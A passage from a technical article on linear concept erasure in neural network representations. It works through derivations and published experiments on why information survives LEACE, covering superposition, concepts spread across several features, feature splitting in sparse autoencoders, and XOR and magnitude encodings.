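Apart from errors in fitting the eraser, interference alone therefore cannot explain any of the leakage that Avitan and colleagues measured after LEACE. A superposition explanation also needs some other effect, which could arise where one of the derivation's assumptions fails.

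### Three features in a plane

Elhage and colleagues give the equilateral triangle as the best arrangement for three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions. Take $u_1 = (1, 0)$, $u_2 = (-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $u_3 = (-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, which are 120 degrees apart, and let each feature be independently on (1) or off (0). If all three are equally common, the data have the same variance in every direction, so whitening only rescales them and LEACE simply removes the first coordinate (again a derivation):

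$$r(x) = \left(0,\; \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}(f_2 - f_3)\right)$$

The eight possible inputs move as follows:

| Features 2 and 3 | Position with feature 1 off | Position with feature 1 on | Position after LEACE, in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Only 2 on | (−0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0, 0.87) |
| Only 3 on | (−0.5, −0.87) | (0.5, −0.87) | (0, −0.87) |
| Both on | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

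Switching feature 1 on or off no longer moves the point. If the three features have different frequencies, LEACE projects obliquely, but it still preserves only the difference between features 2 and 3. The three directions add up to zero, so $Pu_1 = 0$ implies $Pu_2 = -Pu_3$.

Before the erasure, the best linear estimate of $f_1$ explains two thirds of its variance, while a nonlinear decoder can determine $f_1$ exactly except at the origin, where "all off" and "all on" coincide. If each feature is on a tenth of the time, guessing "off" at the origin is wrong for one input in a thousand. After the erasure, neither decoder can explain any of the variance.

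Because of the overlap, the erasure instead damages features 2 and 3. They now point in opposite directions along one line, and the share of each one's variance that a linear estimate explains falls from two thirds to one half. These fractions match the values Elhage and colleagues find for a feature's dimensionality, the fraction of a dimension available to it, which is 2/3 in a triangle and 1/2 in an opposite pair. The best nonlinear guess of $f_2$ is now wrong for one input in a hundred, up from one in a thousand, because having both features on looks the same as having both off.

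This kind of damage is usually small in a high-dimensional space. *Hidden not Deleted* notes that if two directions have cosine $\rho$, removing one by orthogonal projection leaves the other with a fraction $1 - \rho^2$ of its squared length. The loss is a quarter at 120 degrees and averages 1/768 for two random directions in 768 dimensions. An oblique projection can preserve one chosen neighbouring direction exactly, but the same paper proves that it must then stretch some vectors by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. This minimum is 1.15 at 120 degrees and 7.1 at a cosine of −0.99. At a cosine of −1, the two features are exactly opposite, and no linear map can remove one and keep the other.

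### Linear representation and linear accessibility

Recent work on superposition mostly concerns how well a linear probe can read a feature before erasure, not what survives erasure. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish *linear representation*, the sum of features times directions used above, from *linear accessibility*, where a fixed probe vector recovers each value to within a set error. They consider $m$ features of which at most $k$ are active at once. About $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough for nonlinear decoding. Linear decoding may take about $k^2\log m$, and they prove that this number cannot be reduced by much. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the dimensions needed for nonlinear decoding and quadruples those needed for linear decoding. The quadratic growth comes from requiring linear decoding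 to succeed on every possible combination of active features. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* shows that about $k\log m$ dimensions are enough for it to succeed with high probability on any one combination when the directions are drawn at random. Whether a linearly represented concept is recoverable thus depends on how one decodes it, as *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) stresses, and Shi and colleagues add that a claim of recovery needs a model of the inputs as well as a readout procedure.

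None of these results implies that LEACE leaves anything behind. They explain why a nonlinear decoder can extract $f_1$ from the sum when a linear one performs poorly, but after the edit the sum no longer contains $f_1$. Garg and colleagues' finding does matter for erasure, though, because it shows that the vector that represents a feature can differ from the vector that best reads it, and can even be nearly perpendicular to it. LEACE sends the representing vector to zero, whereas INLP removes the vector its classifier uses to read the feature, which may leave some of the feature in place for a later round.

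### Erasing one of two opposite features

The experiments in *Hidden not Deleted* satisfy the assumptions of the derivation almost exactly. They use a small autoencoder whose input has 16 independent features, each present a tenth of the time with a strength between 0.2 and 1. A linear encoder compresses the features into four dimensions, and a decoder with rectified outputs estimates all 16 from the result. In the main experiments, the researchers fixed the encoder so that two of the features, A and B, pointed in exactly opposite directions.

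The researchers scored B's output by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen input with B gets a higher score than a randomly chosen input without it (ties count as half). A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Before any edit, the AUROC averaged 0.853 over 30 trained models. The researchers fitted LEACE to the presence of B on separate data and passed the edited representations to the unchanged decoder. The AUROC fell to 0.502, and the mean squared error for A rose from 0.0203 to 0.0440. Always answering zero for A would give an error of about 0.041 (calculated from the input distribution), so erasing B also destroyed A completely, which the geometry made unavoidable.

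The paper's main subject is a different way to silence B, by training the decoder to keep B's output small while the encoder stays fixed. This reduced B's score to 0.504 and left A's error at 0.0203. But B was still in the representation, and resetting a single number, the bias of B's output, to its old value brought the score back to 0.820. After LEACE, no change to the decoder could bring the score back, because B's direction no longer reaches the decoder.

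The score of 0.502 matches the derivation, but it comes from a single readout that the researchers trained before the edit, so it doesn't test the stronger claim that no classifier can recover B. The researchers trained nonlinear probes on models before suppression and after various kinds of further training, but never after LEACE.

### Faint traces and the noise test

The further training produced a pattern that looks very much like a leftover. Starting from the models with a suppressed B output, the researchers unfroze the encoder and trained only the other 15 outputs for 5,000 steps. They then trained a linear probe and a nonlinear one, made of boosted decision trees, to detect B in the four-dimensional representation. Finally, they added random noise to the representation, with a standard deviation of 10% of the representation's typical size before suppression.

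| Models | Length of B's direction | Linear probe | Tree probe | Tree probe with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the further training | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.915 |
| Other outputs trained, B present in the inputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 | 0.506 |
| Other outputs trained, B always absent from the inputs | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 | 0.915 |

In the middle row, a linear probe scores near chance and a nonlinear probe scores well above it. This gap appeared after training, not after LEACE. B interferes with the reconstruction of the other features and can't help predict them because it is independent of them, so training shrank B's direction to about an eightieth of its original length. When the training inputs never contained B, its direction kept its full length.

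The encoding of B remains linear throughout because the encoder is a matrix. The tree probe can detect the faint signal because the toy data contain no noise. In about 21% of inputs, none of the other 15 features is active, so the representation is exactly zero if B is absent and slightly off zero if B is present. A probe that recognised only these cases and guessed on all the others would score 0.68 (a derivation), close to the tree probe's 0.718. Adding noise hides this small difference, and the tree probe's score falls to 0.506.

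The bottom row of the table shows interference without fading. B's direction has not changed, but the other directions have, and the linear probe now does much worse than the tree probe. The derivation implies that both probes would fall to 0.5 if LEACE were applied to these models with the exact covariances.

A *fitted* LEACE could still leave a faint trace like the one in the middle row. In the three-feature example, suppose each feature is on a tenth of the time and the eraser is fitted on 10,000 examples. Chance correlations between the features in that sample typically tilt the estimated direction by about 0.7 degrees (a derivation). Switching feature 1 on then moves a point by about 0.012 along the surviving line, on which the three clusters are 0.87 apart. This shift gives a linear probe almost no advantage on new examples. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear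 probe fitted to its optimum on the eraser's own examples has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on them by construction. A sufficiently precise nonlinear probe can detect that the two outer clusters have each split into two points and the middle one into three. It recovers feature 1 as well as it could before the erasure, again with the origin as the only ambiguous point.

So a tree probe that scored above 0.5 after LEACE in the autoencoder would not by itself refute the derivation. The experiment would also need the noise condition, since noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 hides a shift of 0.012 but barely affects clusters 0.87 apart. The noise should be added before any rescaling of the coordinates, as it was in these experiments, because rescaling can enlarge a small shift until the noise no longer hides it. In real representations, many other features vary continuously and already blur small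 shifts, so fitting errors should be harder to exploit than in this example.

The noise test measures how strong a trace is, but it doesn't show whether the encoding is linear, since noise would also hide a faint nonlinear signal. The noise level is also somewhat arbitrary, and *Hidden not Deleted* presents the test as a defined stress test rather than a model of naturally occurring noise.

### Assumptions behind the result

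The derivation needs all of the following, and a leftover can appear when any of them fails.

- One direction carries the whole concept. If the label depends on several features, sending their average contribution to zero need not remove each of them.
- The average value of the feature differs between the classes. Suppose that an active feature is $+1$ or $-1$ equally often, and an inactive one is 0. Its mean is then 0 in both classes, so LEACE leaves it alone, and a nonlinear probe can read its presence from its magnitude.
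- Contributions add without affecting one another. Many networks rescale each representation to a fixed length, which breaks this rule. If two perpendicular features of equal strength are both on, rescaling shrinks the contribution of each to 0.71 of what it would be alone, so the size of one now depends on the presence of the other.
- The eraser uses the true covariances. A finite sample gives it only estimates.
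- The feature is independent of all the others together. Being uncorrelated with each of them separately is not enough, because a combination of several features could still reveal it.

*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) gives some direct evidence on additivity. It compares a vision network's representation of a picture showing an elephant and a pink ball with the sum of its representations of each object alone. Over ten such examples, the sum matched the representation of the combined picture significantly better than the two single-object representations matched each other. Sums of raw pixels showed no such advantage. The match was approximate, and what the sum misses may depend on which objects appear together, which a nonlinear probe could use.

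Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions. If feature 2 tends to occur with feature 1, the cross-covariance points along a mixture of $u_1$ and $u_2$. The eraser sends that mixture to zero and generally leaves part of each feature behind. Features in text often occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* reports that autoencoders trained to record which words occur in passages of text gave related words such as "December" and "Christmas" similar directions, so that the presence of one helped to reconstruct the other.

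Features that rarely occur together also tend to overlap, but by pointing in opposite directions, as Elhage and colleagues found in their small networks. In another experiment from *Hidden not Deleted*, the encoder learned its own directions while the researchers varied how often A and B could appear together. With no restriction, A and B ended up nearly opposite in 5% of training runs. When they could never appear together, this rose to 48%, although the restriction also made each feature slightly rarer. Strong overlap in a trained network may therefore indicate that two features are dependent, and that dependence, unlike the overlap itself, can leave information behind after LEACE.

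## Concepts spread over several linear features

If a concept consists of one independent feature, no classifier can detect it after erasure. Explaining the remaining information by superposition therefore requires a *spread concept*, one whose label depends on several linear features. Linear guardedness requires only equal class means, so an eraser can achieve it by removing the average direction of those features, which can leave the differences between them intact.

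### Two subtypes in a plane

Suppose a language model has one feature for commas and another for full stops, and the concept to erase is "punctuation mark". Words are at $(0,0)$, commas at $(1,0)$ and full stops at $(0,1)$. Half of the inputs are words, a quarter are commas and a quarter are full stops. Before erasure, a straight line separates words from punctuation perfectly.

The mean is $(0,0)$ for words and $(0.5,0.5)$ for punctuation, so the difference lies along the diagonal $(1,1)$. The data are symmetric about that diagonal, and LEACE simply projects it out (a derivation):

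| Input | Before | After LEACE | Position along the other diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | (0, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0 |
| Comma | (1, 0) | (0.75, −0.25) | 0.707 |
| Full stop | (0, 1) | (−0.25, 0.75) | −0.707 |

Both classes now average zero, so the concept is linearly guarded, but a classifier that uses the absolute value of the position is always right. Squaring the position would turn the remaining difference between the classes back into a difference of means, and kernelized erasure uses this fact.

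The two feature directions are perpendicular, and there are as many dimensions as features, so the features are not in superposition and do not interfere. The information that remains after erasure is there entirely because the concept is spread across both features, so calling this "the superposition explanation" is slightly misleading.

The leftover remains even if the model also has a general feature for punctuation, active for both commas and full stops. Suppose this feature adds a third perpendicular direction $u_0$, so that commas sit at $u_0+u_1$ and full stops at $u_0+u_2$. LEACE then removes the direction $u_0 + \tfrac12(u_1+u_2)$, which leaves the difference between commas and full stops at full size, with words still midway between them. This kind of leftover requires only that members of the concept vary in some way that non-members don't, which is probably true of most named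 concepts.

How much LEACE leaves behind depends on whether the subtypes exclude each other. If an input had both features active, at $(1,1)$, LEACE would move it to the same place as an input with neither, and a nonlinear probe could not separate the two. LEACE therefore leaves less information about a concept whose subtypes often occur together.

### The rank of the covariance difference

The example extends to $k$ mutually exclusive subtypes. An input with the concept has subtype $i$ with probability $q_i$ and adds the direction $u_i$ to the representation. An input without the concept adds none of these directions. All other features are independent of both the concept and the subtype. The difference between the class means is $\delta = q_1u_1 + \dots + q_ku_k$, and any affine eraser $x \mapsto Px + b$ that achieves linear guardedness must have $P\delta = 0$. The other features contribute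 the same covariance to both classes and cancel, so the class covariance difference after erasure is (a derivation)

$$\Delta = \sum_{i=1}^{k} q_i\,(Pu_i)(Pu_i)^\top, \qquad \text{where} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{k} q_i\,Pu_i = 0$$

The second equation makes the $k$ vectors $Pu_i$ linearly dependent, so they span at most $k-1$ dimensions and $\Delta$ has rank at most $k-1$. For LEACE, the rank is exactly $k-1$ when the subtype directions are linearly independent, because LEACE maps only the line through $\delta$ to zero. All the nonzero eigenvalues of $\Delta$ are positive, so inputs with the concept vary more than inputs without it.

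If the class without the concept has $l$ subtypes of its own, the bound becomes $k + l - 2$, and some eigenvalues can be negative. This case is more realistic for gender, because neither class is simply the absence of the other.

The size of the eigenvalues matters as well as their number. If the $k$ subtypes are equally common and their directions are perpendicular with length 1, LEACE removes only $1/k$ of each direction's squared length, so with ten subtypes nine tenths remains. The covariance difference has $k-1$ eigenvalues of $1/k$, so each direction is less visible in it when there are more subtypes.

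CovMatch, which removes two directions of this difference, would fully erase a concept with three subtypes and leave $k-3$ directions of one with more. The 14.8 points of gender leakage that remain after CovMatch in the MANCE benchmark would therefore require either at least five subtypes across the two classes or some other explanation. Avitan and colleagues remove only two directions partly because they regard the later eigenvectors as noise. A concept spread over many directions could easily look like noise, since each of its eigenvalues is small and a finite sample blurs them. Plotting the eigenvalues next to those obtained with shuffled labels would help distinguish such a concept from noise.

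### Erasing with subtype labels

If the subtypes are known, LEACE can remove the leftover without nonlinear methods by using $k+1$ classes instead of two, with one for each subtype and one for "none". The class means can be equal only if every $Pu_i$ is zero, which reduces the problem to the case of independent features. The remaining representation is unrelated to the concept. In the punctuation example, all three points merge into one.

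Erasing the full subtype label removes up to $k$ dimensions instead of one. Erasing a coarser label that sorts the $k$ subtypes into $g$ groups leaves at most $k-g$ directions (also a derivation). With one group this is the ordinary binary case, and with $k$ groups nothing remains.

Someone has to supply the subtype labels, though, and may choose too few or too many. Subtypes that are left out stay in the representation. Unnecessary labels remove extra dimensions, because in a finite sample even a random label has a small covariance with the representation, and LEACE removes the corresponding direction. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) works through the extreme case, in which an entire second embedding is the concept and there are as many labels as the representation has dimensions. The cross-covariance matrix is then invertible, and the only matrix $P$ that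 sends all its columns to zero is the zero matrix, so exact LEACE deletes everything, even though the covariances in the paper's example are small.

### What superposition adds

Spread alone explains why a leftover exists, but superposition changes how much of it there is and what it costs to remove.

A network that stores more features than it has dimensions can store more subtypes than an eraser can remove without damaging other features. An orthogonal projection that drops $m$ of $d$ dimensions removes, on average, a fraction $m/d$ of the squared length of a random direction. For 50 subtypes in 768 dimensions, that is 6.5%, which may well do little harm to other features. For several hundred subtypes, the loss is no longer small. If the subtype directions span the whole space, erasing with subtype labels leaves nothing.

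Erasure also damages some features more than others, because feature directions are not random. In the word autoencoders of *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, the directions of 10,000 words clustered by meaning at 200 dimensions, with distinct clusters for groups such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when training penalised large weights. Features close in meaning to the erased subtypes are therefore likely to point in similar directions and lose more than average.

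Clustering has a second effect, which works in the eraser's favour. If $k$ equally common subtypes have directions of length 1 and every pair has cosine $c$, projecting out their average direction removes the following share of each one's squared length (a derivation):

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,c}{k}$$

With ten subtypes, the share is 10% when the directions are perpendicular and 55% when $c = 0.5$. It reaches 100% only when all the directions coincide. The lowest possible value of $c$ is $-1/(k-1)$, where the directions cancel exactly, so the class means are already equal and LEACE removes nothing. The same number of subtypes can therefore leave a large or small leftover, depending on whether training has pushed their directions together or apart. There is some reason to expect subtypes that never occur on the same input to spread out, and subtypes that share a context to cluster. Which tendency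 is stronger for the subtypes of unsafe answers, for example, has to be measured.

Superposition can even hide a spread concept from the covariance difference. For example, six features could have directions that point to the corners of a regular hexagon, with exactly one active at a time and all equally common. If the first, third and fifth are subtypes of the concept and the others are subtypes of its absence, the two classes form triangles with the same centre and covariance matrix. LEACE and CovMatch then change nothing, yet a nonlinear probe can identify every corner. This could not happen with six linearly independent directions, because the covariance difference would have its full rank of four. There is no obvious reason why a network would arrange features in a way so inconvenient for its own linear layers, but the example shows that a small covariance difference does not rule out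 linear features.

### Features that correlate with the concept

A concept can also be spread over features that are not subtypes of it. For example, a model of biographies that represents each profession by its own feature also represents gender to some extent, because professions differ in their share of women.

Suppose there are only nurses, surgeons and engineers, each profession has its own direction, and there is no gender feature. Women and men are equally common. The women are 60% nurses, 20% surgeons and 20% engineers, and the men are 20% nurses, 40% surgeons and 40% engineers. Guessing gender from profession is right 70% of the time. LEACE fitted to gender removes the direction $0.4u_1 - 0.2u_2 - 0.2u_3$, where $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ are the directions for nurses, surgeons and engineers. We can derive that the three professions are then evenly spaced on a line, with nurses in the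 middle.

This resembles the punctuation example, except that the classes overlap. Women are mostly in the middle and men mostly at the two ends, and both groups have the same mean. The three professions are still distinct points, so a nonlinear probe can identify the profession and guess gender correctly 70% of the time, the same as before the erasure.

Finer labels don't help here. Erasing profession along with gender would remove the leftover information, but the eraser was supposed to preserve profession.

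Correlated features can leave two different signatures. In the earlier example with a separate gender coordinate, LEACE wrote gender into the profession coordinate, so a linear probe could predict gender within each profession. In this example, gender is unpredictable within each profession. A real representation of biographies probably contains both signatures, since names and pronouns give it plenty of gender information besides the profession.

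Several facial attributes could carry information about whether a face is labeled "male". In the CelebA photographs that Avitan and colleagues use, the label "male" has a correlation of about 0.8 in absolute value with wearing lipstick, and its other close correlates are heavy makeup, the absence of a beard, attractiveness and stubble. If "male" and lipstick each applied to half of the photographs, a correlation of that size would let lipstick alone predict the label correctly 90% of the time (calculated from the correlation). A probe that can still detect lipstick after the erasure of "male" can therefore also predict most of the "male" labels. However, these correlations are between labels, so they don't establish that the image model gives each attribute its own direction.

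### Do labelled concepts split into several features?

The main tool for finding these features is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained to reconstruct each representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *C²R* (2026) describes how the encoder turns a representation into a much longer vector that is mostly zeros. Each entry of that vector, called a *latent*, ideally corresponds to one meaningful feature. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many latents active at once. The method assumes that representations are sums of sparse linear features.

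Dictionaries often split a labelled concept into several latents, which is called *feature splitting*. This typically happens when researchers train a larger dictionary on the same representations. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into separate latents for question marks, full stops and commas. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines feature splitting as the replacement of a broad latent by several specific ones that together cover the same inputs and hardly overlap. This definition closely matches the case of a concept with mutually exclusive subtypes.

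Individual neurons provide similar evidence, without any dictionary. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons in the Pythia language models that indicate whether a person is an athlete. They found neurons for particular kinds of athlete, only one of which activated for any given person. They used this pattern to distinguish a union of finer features from a single feature shared by many neurons in superposition, which would make the neurons activate together. On a wider range of text, most of these neurons responded to a sport in general, and the hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada. So "athlete" in these models looks more like a label that correlates with several topics than a category with tidy subtypes. In practice, the two routes to a spread concept may be hard to separate.

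Shi and colleagues describe a test by Bal (2026) of how often labelled concepts match a single latent in a published dictionary for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Only 7 of 83 concepts had a probe direction with a cosine above 0.5 to any latent. Concepts spread over several features would produce this result, but so would a poor dictionary or the known difference between the direction that best reads a feature and the direction that represents it.

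More fundamentally, splitting is weak evidence about the network because the training objective can cause it. Makelov and colleagues (2025), whose work Shi and colleagues review, drew data from two round Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity penalties, a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents scored better on the combined objective than the best dictionary with two latents. The same researchers found that in GPT-2 small, a two-valued attribute for the position of a name was spread over at least ten latents. These may be real subtypes, but nothing about them suggests it, since they responded to small, mostly separate sets of prompts with no discernible meaning.

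Features that need several dimensions also split. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that if such a feature has more dimensions than the number of latents that can be active at once, the dictionary must cover it with many separate directions to reconstruct it accurately. A dictionary can therefore contain several linear features where the network has a single multidimensional one. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) raises the possibility that dictionaries trained from different random starting points would divide up a nonlinear feature differently, so retraining is a sensible check on any proposed list of subtypes. The results so far are mixed. Shi and colleagues report some studies in which individual directions recur and others in which only the subspace they span does.

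### Erasing with dictionary features

One can try to erase a concept spread over several latents by removing each of them. Marks and colleagues (2025) did this for gender with a method called SHIFT, which Shi and colleagues review. They trained a classifier to predict profession from biographies in which gender perfectly predicted profession. They then listed the latents that influenced the classifier, and a person removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession, which were 55 of 67 in Pythia-70M and 43 of 46 in Gemma-2-2B. The table gives accuracy on a balanced test set for the group with the lowest accuracy.

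| Classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 24.4% | 18.2% |
| Same number of random latents removed | 24.4% | 18.0% |
| Selected latents removed | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Selected latents removed, classifier retrained | 89.0% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 91.9% | 93.1% |

Removing dozens of latents clearly reduced the classifier's reliance on gender, whereas removing random ones did not. The counts of removed latents don't estimate how many features carry gender, because the annotator removed everything that looked unrelated to profession. Shi and colleagues note that the experiment also doesn't compare the results with those from removing a gender direction fitted to labels, such as LEACE or a mean projection would provide.

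Work on image generators suggests that more widely spread concepts may be harder to remove. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) reports that churches and parachutes involve more latents, and more dispersed ones, than nudity or the style of Van Gogh, and that its method erased parachutes less well. The paper does not single out churches as a failure, so the evidence is a single case.

Dictionary-based erasure can also leave part of a concept behind. In *feature absorption*, a general latent does not activate on inputs that a more specific latent already covers. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of a latent for female names that activates on all of them except "Lily". Deleting that latent leaves "Lily" still represented as female. LEACE avoids this particular problem because it uses labels, which cover "Lily" along with the other names. *ESSI*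 (2026) guards against such omissions by probing the edited activations directly instead of the dictionary's latents, so the probe can detect a concept through latents that the edit missed.

Removing latents also damages other concepts. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) found that some latents have heavily overlapping activation ranges for different concepts. It therefore proposes suppressing a latent strongly only at values that clearly belong to the target concept. That rule is nonlinear, so it loses the main advantage of LEACE, which is a single affine map with a guarantee.

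Direct comparisons between the two approaches are scarce. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) tests LEACE alongside an orthogonal eraser and one based on SPLiCE, which decomposes an image embedding into a sparse sum of concept vectors. It aims to find which concepts explain a vision model's behaviour, not what a nonlinear probe can recover after erasure. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026), Shi, Wei and colleagues used dictionary features to restore concepts that other kinds of erasure had suppressed in image generators.

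No study seems to have used dictionary features to measure what linear erasure leaves behind. A fairly simple experiment would apply LEACE, find the latents whose activity still depends on the concept, and project out their directions as well. It would then compare the drop in a nonlinear probe's accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of random latents of similar strength. A large drop relative to this control would show that the remaining information lies in a limited set of directions, but not that those directions are separate linear features, because a dictionary that had split one curved feature into pieces would give the same result.

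## Concepts encoded by nonlinear structure

Superposition explains the leftover information as linear features. The rival explanation is that the concept has nonlinear structure. Let $s$ be the coordinates of the representation within some small subspace. A concept has nonlinear structure if its value is a nonlinear function of $s$, such as a product or an angle, and the network adds no fixed direction for the concept or any of its subtypes. A linear probe's failure does not establish nonlinear structure, because a linearly represented feature need not be linearly accessible. Linear erasure can leave a nonlinear code intact or destroy it completely.

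### Products of two features

The four-corner example is a code of this kind. Its coordinates are two independent features, $a$ and $b$, each $+1$ or $-1$ equally often, so that $x = (a, b)$. The label is their exclusive or (XOR), which indicates whether they differ. LEACE leaves these points unchanged, even though the product $ab$ determines the label.

This depends on exact balance. If $a$ has mean $\alpha$ and $b$ has mean $\beta$, the covariance between $x$ and the product $ab$ is (a derivation)

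$$\left(\beta(1-\alpha^2),\; \alpha(1-\beta^2)\right)$$

As soon as either mean differs from zero, LEACE removes one of the two dimensions:

| Mean of $a$ | Mean of $b$ | What varies after LEACE | Nonlinear probe for XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $a$ and $b$ | Always right |
| 0 | 0.2 | $b$ alone | No better than chance |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | $a - b$ | Always right |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | $0.44a - b$ | Always right |

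In the second row, $b$ is usually $+1$, so the features usually differ when $a$ is $-1$ and match when $a$ is $+1$. LEACE therefore deletes $a$, and $b$ alone doesn't reveal whether the features differ. In the last two rows, the absolute value of the surviving coordinate does reveal this. With noise, the result would change gradually between these cases.

A concept can appear nonlinear because the researcher's label is an XOR of features that the network represents linearly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy, but distinguished "mine" from "yours", relative to the player to move, with 99% accuracy. A stone's colour is the XOR of its ownership and whose turn it is, so a nonlinear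 probe could recover colour from two linear features whether or not the network uses colour.

XORs can also preserve a concept that is a linear feature. Suppose the network stores the product $ab$ in its own direction, so that $x = a\,u_1 + b\,u_2 + ab\,u_3$, with balanced features and linearly independent directions. If LEACE erases $b$, it removes only the term $b\,u_2$. The representation still contains $a$ and $ab$, and multiplying them gives $b$ because $a^2 = 1$ (also a derivation). The result about single independent features doesn't apply here because $b$ is independent of $a$ and of $ab$ separately, but not of the two together.

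Language models do seem to contain such directions. The online post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* trained linear probes on layer 14 activations of LLaMA-2-13B, taken after short statements about where cities are. Each statement began with "Alice:" or "Bob:", and half of them contained "not". The XOR of those two properties has no obvious use, yet a linear probe predicted it almost perfectly on held-out statements. A probe that computes "or" would get 75%. When the model's weights were shuffled, probes could still detect both properties but did not beat 75% on their XOR, so training must have produced the XOR direction.

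In a variation close to an erasure experiment, the author split the statements by whether they contained "not" and subtracted each group's mean from its members. Linear probes could then no longer detect "not", but they could still predict its XOR with "Alice". If the "Alice" direction also survives, a nonlinear probe could recover "not" by multiplying the "Alice" and XOR readouts.

Readers who tried to repeat the main result had less success. One reader, using a different model, got over 90% on each of two properties but at most 75% on their XOR. Another found that Pythia-70M, a very small language model, exceeded 75% only in its last layer and at one point in training. The original dataset was also small, with 3,000 statements for a 5,120-dimensional representation, although the author later ran similar tests with 10,000 inputs.

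A likely cause, suggested by a commenter on the post, is that the network computes one feature slightly differently when another is present. If the direction of $a$ shifts from $u$ to $u + \varepsilon b v$, then $a$ contributes $a\,u + \varepsilon\,ab\,v$ (derived here), which includes a faint XOR feature of strength $\varepsilon$. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of small networks that compute many Boolean functions at once, also finds that XORs become linearly readable as a by-product. In those networks, reading an XOR takes weights about 2.4 times as large as reading a basic feature (calculated from the published weights). The mechanism could apply to gender as well as to "not", but a faint XOR would leave only a faint trace, which noise could easily hide.

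### Magnitude along a direction

In a magnitude code, the concept depends on how far the representation lies from some central value, not on which side it lies. LEACE does not change such a code if inputs with the concept lie at $+1$ and $-1$ equally often and all others lie at 0. If instead 60% of the inputs with the concept lie at $+1$ and 40% at $-1$, their mean is 0.2. This slight asymmetry is enough for LEACE to delete the whole direction, which removes all information about the concept, provided that everything else in the representation is independent of the concept (a derivation).

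BlueDot, an organisation that runs AI safety courses, published a puzzle based on a code of this kind. A small network detects eight properties of short texts, such as whether they mention food, a person or a country. The designers encoded one of the eight nonlinearly in a 64-dimensional hidden layer, and solvers had to find out which one and how.

One solver trained a logistic regression and a small neural network to predict each property from that layer. For seven properties, both probes had an AUROC of at least 0.995. For "country", the linear probe scored 0.487 and the neural network 0.987. No Boolean combination of two other properties matched the "country" labels more than 51.2% of the time. A classifier using squares and products of the leading coordinates reached 0.973. Most of its performance came from a single axis, which had a cosine of 0.87 with the direction for "food".

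The network encoded two unrelated properties along one direction. A text mentions food if it lies on the positive side and a country if it lies close to zero on either side. The square of the food readout alone predicted "country" with an AUROC of 0.976. LEACE would remove almost nothing if used to erase "country", and deleting the direction by hand would also destroy "food".

The puzzle shows that comparing linear and nonlinear probes can reveal a nonlinear encoding, but not that ordinary training produces one, because the designers built it in. The solver also trained a new network with a penalty whenever a linear classifier could detect "country". The penalty did not specify a shape, but the network placed the texts about countries in two clumps with the other texts between them. A linear probe scored 0.519 and a nonlinear one 0.974. Training a network against linear probes can therefore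 create nonlinear structure. LEACE and INLP do not retrain the network, so they do not push it toward such structure.

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that magnitude codes can arise without such pressure. The researchers trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time into a single vector, to repeat up to nine random symbols from a set of 30. The smallest networks used roughly the same direction for a symbol wherever it appeared and encoded its position by magnitude. The researchers call this an *onion representation* because the network reads the largest layer first, subtracts it and then reads the next.

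To test this, they edited the final vector to make the network output a different symbol at a chosen position. Some edits exchanged the linear subspace corresponding to each symbol or pair of neighbouring symbols, while others added a rescaled difference between two symbol vectors. The table shows how often the edits worked.

| Edit | 64 units | 128 units | 256 units | 1,024 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
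| Subspace for each symbol | 0% | 1% | 18% | 100% |
| Subspace for each pair | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% |
| Rescaled symbol vectors | 87% | 89% | 91% | 94% |

The rescaling edit also works in large networks that have separate subspaces, so its success alone doesn't identify an onion code. The evidence for an onion code is that the rescaling edit succeeds and both linear edits fail in the 64-unit network. Csordás and colleagues found the code only in small GRUs, on a task that suits it, and did not test transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

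Erasure would leave little of an ideal onion code. Let the vector for symbols $t_1, t_2, \dots$ be $s_1e_{t_1} + s_2e_{t_2} + \dots$, where $e_t$ is the direction for symbol $t$ and $s_j$ is the scale for position $j$. To erase the first symbol's identity, LEACE must remove all differences between symbol directions. The other positions use the same directions, so this erases the entire sequence (a derivation). Real networks scale each coordinate somewhat differently, so some of the sequence might survive. The ideal code also fits the formula from *Toy Models of Superposition*, a sum of values times fixed directions, though many of its directions are parallel.

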